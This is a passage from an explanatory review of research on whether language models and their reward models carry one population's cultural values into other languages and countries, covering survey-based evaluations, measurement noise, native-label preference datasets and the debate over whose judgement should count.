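With English prompts, the models' answers tended to be closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and Chile, and furthest from those of people in Egypt, Libya, Myanmar and Bangladesh. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.82 for China and 0.79 for Egypt. Some countries are easier to match because their opinions are close to the world average, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all countries' answers as if it were a model. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as this average for the United States, better for some other rich countries, and worse for most of the rest. Chile had one of the highest raw scores, but DeepSeek-R1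 still did worse than the average there.

They then used the WVS's own translations of the questions to switch languages for ten countries where the survey had used only one language. The table gives scores for two of these countries.

| Prompt | China, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
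| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, "answer as someone from this country" | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language and country | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

Across all models, countries and prompt types, using the local language raised the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. It helped less for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, perhaps because Spanish prompts produce answers that average over many Spanish-speaking countries. These gains are evidence against the strongest version of the export hypothesis, in which a model gives the source population's answers whatever the language.

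The GPT-5 columns are less reassuring. Telling GPT-5 to answer as someone from China raised its score by 0.061, but writing to it in Chinese raised it by only 0.025. For Germany, the instruction added 0.030 and writing in German added nothing. GPT-5 can evidently predict German opinion better than it does by default, so better command of German might not remove the shortfall. German users will usually get the default behavior, since they will seldom state their nationality when they ask for advice.

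Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models generally scored higher and responded more to a change of language, much like the Gemma models in the other study.

### Essays in 16 languages

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) instead collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models, in 16 languages and on 14 topics, including gender, immigration and public transport. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A simple classifier learned to separate the passages for and against, then placed the neutral ones between them on a scale from −1 to 1. The average position of the neutral passages, after standardization, is the paper's "neutral point".

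Differences in wording among the ten neutral prompts for each combination of model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the total variation. Of the remaining 12%, language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62%, topic alone for 26%, and the choice of model and its interactions for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Answers about democracy were most supportive in Arabic and least supportive in Japanese, while answers about public transport differed most between Portuguese and Chinese.

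The models came from nine developers in five countries, yet they shifted in similar ways. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61. This may be because text in each language reflects its speakers' views and all the models learn those views from it. To test this, Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with WVS answers on 11 of the topics. They found no significant correlation on any topic after correcting for multiple tests.

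That result is weak evidence of absence. With 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. The measure could also miss a difference in values because each model supplies its own endpoints. If the Arabic passages for and against gender policies were both more conservative than the English ones, a neutral passage halfway between them would get the same score in both languages. Each language also had only one translation of the prompt phrases, so some of the shared pattern may come from particular word choices.

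A second test found a more uniform lean. An AI judge compared passages for and against the same position and rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. In all 11 models, most of the uneven pairs favored the supporting side, and the imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change. The opposing passages also contained more hedging in every language. A common slant across languages is closer to what value export would produce, but the study has no human ratings of these pairs and did not compare the slant with any population's views.

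### Value concepts inside the models

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked at models' internal representations instead of their answers. They studied seven concepts, among them fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness. For each one, they took pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as a request for breakfast instructions and a request for bomb instructions, and averaged the difference between the model's internal representations of the two:

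$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i^{+} - r_i^{-})$$

The resulting vector *v* is a direction inside the model. If it captures harmfulness, a harmless text's representation should lie further along it than a harmful text's. Xu and colleagues then used the English vector to sort Swahili pairs, for example, and checked whether it did at least as well as the Swahili vector.

In Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, concepts transferred mostly from the dominant language to the others. Qwen, trained mainly on Chinese and English, showed a similar pattern. BLOOMZ had a more even mix, with 30% English, and its concepts transferred in both directions except in the languages with the least text. Part of the asymmetry may occur because vectors from other languages can easily outperform a poor Swahili vector, but the researchers report that accuracy alone doesn't explain it.

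A model could plausibly export values this way, since the dominant language seems to supply the concepts it applies in other languages. The result doesn't show that this happens, because the researchers machine-translated all the test data from English and kept the original labels. They leave cultural differences to later work and suggest that an English vector's errors in another language might reveal where values diverge, though that would require labels from native speakers.

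### Wording, answer order and noise

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many findings about models' cultural values come from the design of the test. They put 180 opinion questions to five leading models, reversed the order of the options, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

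Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. When GPT-4o had to choose whose lives to save, it seemed to value people from some of 11 countries more than others. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so every time. Preference pairs also lack a neutral option, so a reward model could count as exporting a value because it scores one answer only slightly above the other.

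Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they shuffled the answer options, the country scores correlated with the original ones at 0.966 or higher for every model. But they asked the models for percentages instead of a single choice, and averaging over 144 questions cancels many errors. A correlation across countries is also unaffected by any change that raises or lowers all the scores together. So individual answers may be unstable even if the ranking of countries is stable.

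Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, came to a similar view after testing 12 models on ten WVS questions in English. For each model and question, they compared noise with signal:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Noise is the variation from repeating one prompt plus the variation across 30 wordings, and signal is the spread between the models' average answers. Noise exceeded signal in 42% of cases. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the World Values Survey (WVS) map, comparable to the distance between countries. Yet every model that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, including those from Chinese developers.

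The 42% figure is evidence against claims that one model is more Western than another, but much weaker evidence against a lean common to all of them. If every model shares the same lean, the models differ little from each other, so the denominator is small and the ratio is high. Two models could not be assigned a position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, which are among the topics on which populations disagree most.

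The way researchers draw answers from a model can matter as much as the questions. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a Mistral model reason before it answered. When he sampled many answers, the average squared distance between the model's answers and Americans' was 0.022, similar to the distance between Western countries. When he took only the model's most probable output, the distance was 0.188, more than that between Americans and Iranians. The closer match was partly superficial, because the sampled answers weren't correlated with each other the way people's are. In surveys, for example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of small children should stay at home. The correlations between the model's answers differed from Americans' more than those of any two human populations in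 the study differed from each other.

Even a stable answer may be a weak predictor of a model's behavior. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a comparison of three common ways to measure a model's values. All three were sensitive to small changes in the input, and the measured values correlated only weakly with what the models did in situations where those values mattered.

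### Other causes of the same pattern

A chatbot can look American without having American values, just as an undecided reward model could seem closest to the most divided groups in Elle's study. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, a model that said yes half the time at random would be 6 points from Americans, 48 from Nigerians and 31 from Swedes in the WVS figures. A model that cautiously chooses middle answers can look American for the same reason. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all the countries it studied were close together and near the middle of almost every scale. Researchers can partly guard against this problem by checking questions on which Americans are far from the middle.

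Other causes involve real values or assumptions but not a reward model. The pretraining text may be mostly English, or a Danish website may mostly discuss American politics. The model may also default to an American or international audience unless the prompt names a country, as GPT-5's scores for Germany suggest. A Dutch prompt that was awkwardly machine-translated could resemble English text and elicit the answers associated with it.

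Even when a finished chatbot clearly expresses the source population's values, researchers can't tell from its answers which stage of training introduced them. The base model and supervised fine-tuning can both contribute, and Ryan and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of Llama 2 couldn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the reward model. To separate the stages, researchers would have to put the same questions to the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the final chatbot, and have the reward model score the possible answers. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, outsiders can question only the final chatbot.

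A chatbot's survey answers are also an unreliable guide to the values of the reward model used to train it. The Starling reward model preferred certain countries, but the chatbot trained with it barely showed that preference. A chatbot whose answers match Danish opinion could therefore still have been trained with a reward model that favors American views.

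## Experiments that add judgements from the target population

Several research groups have added local information to learn what unlabeled text can't show about contested pairs. This information ranges from native speakers' ratings of thousands of answers to a short list of norms taken from survey results. The resulting models usually do better on tests of local culture, but most of these tests either avoid questions that divide people or use an AI model to decide which answer fits the culture.

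### Native labels on cultural questions

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Many came from existing datasets. Native speakers who had lived abroad wrote others after searching social media for posts about culture shock. Nine language models answered the questions, and native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fit local expectations. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question formed a preference pair.

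The researchers used DPO to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs, then tested them on 150 other questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer against a human-written reference answer. Its scores correlated with native annotators' ratings at 0.93, so they reflect local judgement fairly directly. The table shows scores averaged across the four models.

| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
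|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 4.18 | 5.35 | – |
| OpenOrca, translated | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| HelpSteer3, human labels on general topics | – | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| CARE questions, the model's own preference signals | 4.25 | 5.58 | 3.55 |
| CARE questions, native labels | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

Native labels on cultural questions gave the best average in every language, with gains of 0.45 points in Arabic, 0.48 in Chinese and 0.22 in Japanese. The native datasets had only 644 training questions in Arabic and 757 in Japanese, compared with about 2,000 and 12,900 pairs in the translated datasets. In Chinese the sizes were similar, at 1,513 questions and 1,700 to 2,000 translated pairs. The gains depended on the starting model, with Llama 3.1 8B improving by 1.1 points in Chinese and Mistral 7B hardly improving in any language.

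The native speakers' judgements don't account for all of the improvement, much of which may come from training on locally relevant questions. HelpSteer3's labels also came from fluent speakers, but they covered general topics, and training on them lowered the Chinese average. MAPO, an earlier method, used CARE's questions but took its preference signals from the model itself. It achieved about 90% of the gain in Arabic, 60% in Chinese and 40% in Japanese.

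This is encouraging for self-training, but only where a culture's members agree on the answer. Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. They kept questions like whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, for which a good answer notes that some do and some don't. Annotators agreed very closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), probably in part because of this choice of topics. CARE shows that native labels can teach a model about a culture, but it provides little evidence about contested questions, such as the case of the woman whose parents oppose her marriage.

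Training on text in the target language can improve a model's cultural knowledge more than labels do. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 on the Japanese test, and CARE's labels raised that to 3.11. A version that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text and instructions scored 5.69, and the same labels raised it to 6.01.

### Indonesian and French votes

IndoPref, the Indonesian test with native labels, covers a wider range of subjects, including mathematics, safety and creative writing (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025). Two groups of native speakers rated each answer for relevance and fluency, then picked a favorite for each prompt, which produced 4,099 preference pairs. The researchers used these pairs to test 12 existing judges and reward models and did not train any.

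Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the native labels most often, on 74% of the pairs. A reward model from the Skywork series reached 72%. Open questions and creative writing were the two easiest categories, with accuracy mostly between 75% and 85%, and translation was the hardest, at 41% to 61%. Taste and values matter most in the two easiest categories, so accuracy should have been lowest there if foreign values caused most of the errors. This is mild evidence that export is not the main problem in everyday Indonesian use. But the instructions directed annotators toward relevance and fluency, and Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were few and came from a narrow demographic range.

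The French government has shown that native votes can also be collected on a much larger scale. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site gathered more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the prompts were in French. Politics and social issues together made up about 13% of the topics, so the data should contain some questions about values.

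Visitors don't need an account, which helps explain the large numbers, but nobody knows their age, education or country. A vote in French could come from Lyon, Dakar or Montreal. Visitors also write their own prompts, so there are no American votes on the same pairs. Under the license, developers can't train on answers from proprietary models. Termignon and colleagues did not train a reward model on the votes, so it is still unknown how useful the votes would be for correcting one.

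### Labels grouped by country

Oh and colleagues trained reward models on local preferences. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), uses ratings from PRISM participants in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It starts from a reward model trained on broad preference data, which they call the global model.

For each country, SCPO first discards pairs on which the global model already agrees with the rater. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

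$$W = \min\Big\{\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_-)}{\beta}\Big),\; 1\Big\}$$

Here *y*₊ is the answer the rater preferred, *y*₋ is the other answer, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.82 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.2 higher than the preferred one, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 higher. The country's reward model then trains on the weighted pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

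The test labels came from other PRISM participants in the same country. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven countries for an older OpenAssistant reward model.

| Training | All test pairs | Pairs where the rater and the global model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs where they disagree, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
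| SCPO, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

SCPO was slightly better overall than ordinary training on the country's data. But where the rater and the global model disagreed, it still agreed with the global model 71% of the time. Training only on disagreements reversed this but made the model worse than chance overall. With a newer reward model, Tülu 3, the benefit of local data almost vanished. The global model scored 62.6%, ordinary training 62.9% and the best version of SCPO 63.0%.

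The 71% isn't an export rate, because each label comes from one person, and the rater and the global model disagreed on about 41% of the test pairs, so many disagreements must reflect personal taste or careless ratings. Oh and colleagues warn against reading these pairs as authentic cultural values, which they say would take ethnographic work to establish. They also note that all their data is in English, so the results may not hold for Spanish in Chile or Hebrew in Israel.

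A more basic problem is that the weighting can treat local values as mistakes. Oh and colleagues reason that the more strongly the global model disagrees with a rater, the more likely the label is wrong. That makes sense for noise, but a firmly held local value produces the same pattern. If the global model scores "the decision is yours" 3 points above the answer about parental approval, a Mexican rater's vote for parental approval counts for a twentieth of a normal vote. SCPO would then learn least from the pairs where the populations differ most. Collecting several local votes on each pair would help separate errors from shared values.

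### Survey norms as a reward

Surveys also record a population's judgements, although not about chatbot answers. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned WVS results into a training signal for nine countries. They looked for questions on which countries' most common answers differed, and used GPT-4o to keep those about core values. This left 62 questions in eight groups, such as religion and gender roles. Each country's most common answer to each question became a norm. For example, one norm for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

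During training, a program matches each question to the nearest group of norms, and GPT-4o-mini compares the model's answer with the country's norms in that group. The reward is −1 if the answer contradicts any norm, 1 if it supports at least one and contradicts none, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 81% of 101 answers checked against Chinese norms.

Training a small Qwen model separately for each country raised its average similarity to that country's WVS answers from 72.5 to 79.5 on a 100-point scale, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 75.9. This test is partly circular, because the WVS also supplied the norms. In two more independent tests, the models moved closer to all nine countries' published scores on a different values questionnaire, and their average score for detecting offensive content in the countries' languages rose from 41 to 48. The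 researchers also had GPT-4o compare open-ended answers, but they showed it the WVS norms first.

Using survey answers as rewards is inexpensive and adds real information about the population. But turning the most common answer into a rule ignores how large the majority is. In the Pew survey, 55% of Pakistanis favored the family's choice. If that view became a rule, training would penalize every answer telling the woman in Lahore that the decision is hers, just as if all Pakistanis had agreed. The method also assumes that people who endorse a principle want chatbots to repeat it.

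One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A PRISM participant asked whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms answered that they should, because family is very important in Iraq. Zhao and colleagues present this as a better answer than the fine-tuned model's more neutral reply. But anyone in Iraq who asks this question for personal reasons has probably already gone against the majority's view.

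### Judges that reason about local norms

A reward model can also use what language models and written sources already contain about a culture. Think-as-Locals, the training method proposed in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, has a reward model write criteria for the relevant culture before it chooses between two answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct choice, and the reward is larger if the criteria made that choice more probable than it would have been without them.

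The training data includes CARE's native judgements, HelpSteer3 and the researchers' own pairs. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. But an existing reasoning reward model rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on comparable data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the data, and perhaps three points from the new method. Because AI models wrote CARB's answer key, the higher scores show that the model got better at recognizing local norms, but its judgements may not be closer to local people's preferences.

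*CRISP* begins with about 1,600 written norms from three existing datasets. AI agents turned them into everyday situations that hint at the norm without stating it. GPT-5.6 Sol was then given the norm and scored many possible answers, and these scores were used to form the preference pairs that trained the reward model. In one situation, a worker in Germany receives a farewell gift from colleagues. The CRISP model favored opening it in front of the group, which fits the recorded norm. General reward models favored thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

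Such errors matter when a reward model is used to train a chatbot. Training Qwen3-4B with the CRISP reward raised its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 57.6, while training it with a general Skywork reward model lowered the score to 24.0. The researchers found that badly formatted output partly explained a much smaller drop in another run, and it may also explain part of this one.

Two people checked the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave on NormCompass by scoring 100 of the same answers, and GPT's scores matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's. But they were also given the written norm, so they could check whether GPT applied it sensibly, but not whether most Germans would choose that advice. The difference may be slight for the gift, but a handbook's sentence about respecting parents wouldn't be enough to decide what to tell a particular daughter.

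### Using a few native labels to find contested topics

Developers could also use native labels to find where an adapted reward model shouldn't be trusted. The procedure below is an inference from the evidence, and no study discussed here has tested all of it across two cultures.

1. Draw a random sample of pairs in the target language and have several members of the target population judge each one.
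2. Compare their majority choices with the adapted model's choices, topic by topic.
3. Where the two often differ, have source judges label the same pairs. If they side with the model, the topic is probably contested. If they side with the native judges, the model is simply making mistakes.
4. On contested topics, have the model abstain, leave its pseudo-labels out of self-training, or collect more native labels.

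Suppose family advice makes up 15% of the pairs and two-thirds of those are contested, while all other pairs are shared. The overall contested share, *q*, is then 10%. Suppose also that the model gets 90% of shared pairs right and follows the source on 90% of contested ones. In a sample of 200 pairs, native majorities would reject its choice on about 19 of the 30 family pairs but only 17 of the other 170, so even this small sample would reveal the problem. If the model then stopped scoring family advice, its accuracy for the target population would be 90% on the remaining pairs, compared with 82% on all pairs before. But it would also stop scoring the third of family pairs that are shared.

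Rare topics are harder to find with a random sample. If family advice made up 1% of the pairs, a sample of 200 would contain about two such pairs. Developers could add pairs on topics where surveys show large differences, much as CultureRL chose its questions. They would still need the random sample to estimate *q*, because a sample chosen for likely disagreement would inflate the estimate.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, tested a related idea with human votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from 17 AI judges. They modeled the two kinds of label together:

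$$P_{\text{human}} = \sigma(X^{\top}\theta), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(X^{\top}\theta + W^{\top}a)$$

*X* describes the difference between two answers, θ is what people value, and *W*ᵀ*a* is the judge's departure from human preferences. Du and colleagues' method selects the pairs that reveal most about θ after accounting for this departure. It reduced the estimated harm to the resulting chatbot's choices by 29% compared with a method that ignored the departure when selecting pairs. In the cross-cultural case, the source-trained reward model would replace the AI judge. Du and colleagues also show that a judge's errors can cancel out in a random sample but not among the pairs selected for labeling, so a good average score doesn't make the judge's pseudo-labels safe on a particular topic.

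A small set of labels can also be used to label a much larger dataset. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on a language model's internal representations of 500 labeled pairs, then used it to label 50,000 more. On one standard dataset, training with these new labels worked better than training directly on the 500, even though the classifier's accuracy was only 58%, 62% and 75% on three datasets. The training experiments used standard preference data and an AI judge, so they didn't test whether the method works when the population changes.

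If only 10% of the pairs are contested, a random sample of 500 labelled pairs includes about 50 contested ones. A simple classifier could learn general quality from the other 450 and still get the contested pairs wrong. Galatolo and Beloucif report that in a small Llama model before alignment, the answers that PRISM participants chose and those they rejected had clearly different average representations. After alignment, the difference was much smaller or had disappeared. Local preferences may therefore be easier to learn from a base model than from a finished chatbot.

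### Whose judgement should count

The export rate uses the target majority's choice as the alternative to the source's, but the majority's choice may not be the right answer for every user. The woman asking about her marriage may be one of the many Pakistanis who don't think the family should decide. And if a target majority preferred an answer that helped a man beat his wife, few people would want the reward model to adopt that preference.

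Universalists hold that some standards apply to everyone, whatever the local majority thinks. For example, the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) requires both spouses' "free and full consent" to marriage. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends such standards in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Critics reply that supposedly universal values are often just Western ones. Nussbaum answers that people can adapt their wishes to what they have been allowed to hope for, so a majority's approval doesn't prove that an arrangement is good for those who live under it.

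This argument strongly supports a few firm limits, but not exporting everything the source population prefers. The right to free consent rules out telling the woman to marry against her will, but still allows advising her to wait and ask a trusted relative to mediate. Even refusals need a separate argument, because native speakers who checked M-RewardBench sometimes preferred a helpful answer where the benchmark required a refusal.

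CultureRL comes closest to the local-majority view. Zhao and colleagues define the goal as responses that "conform to the cultural norms associated with a user's origin." Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) similarly argues that a just society is faithful to its members' shared understandings. Supporters of this view can point out that every chatbot has some default, and that people who live with a norm have a better claim to set it than a company's raters in another country. But they have difficulty accounting for dissent. Walzer thought that where members disagree, a society should be faithful to the disagreement, and giving every minority opinion a reward of −1 fails to do that. Oh and colleagues also warn that national averages can hide the views of internal minorities.

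Pluralists want a system that can serve people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues, whose framework Oh and colleagues adopt, distinguish three versions. An "Overton" model presents a range of reasonable views, a steerable model takes the perspective it is asked to, and a distributional model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. For the marriage question, an Overton model could explain both courses of action and what she might lose by each. A steerable model could find out how much her parents' approval matters to her and base its advice on that. A distributional model makes more sense for simulating a survey than for advising one person, who would in effect get a random draw from her neighbors' opinions.

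One complaint is that pluralism avoids giving advice. A pluralist can reply that the model can still advise the woman firmly once it knows what she cares about, and that this respects her more than guessing from her nationality. *CRISP*'s ethics statement similarly describes its norms as "contextual references rather than universal prescriptions" and warns against assumptions based on a person's cultural identity. But reward models have had trouble using long descriptions of users, and many users won't provide one. Oh and colleagues add that a model that can adopt any community's perspective could also produce persuasion or misinformation tailored to that community. Pluralists therefore still need a default for users who say nothing about themselves, and limits on which perspectives a model may adopt.

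*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget for human feedback among different groups of users. Developers who divide it in proportion to population may collect too few labels from small minorities for a model to learn their preferences, but splitting it equally among the groups gives each member of a large group less influence.

How to interpret an export rate depends on the answer to this debate. On requests for help with violence, a universalist would want the model to follow the source's refusal even if a local majority wanted the model to help. On family advice, the local-majority view gives a reason to switch to the target population's answer, but the reason is weak where the majority is narrow.
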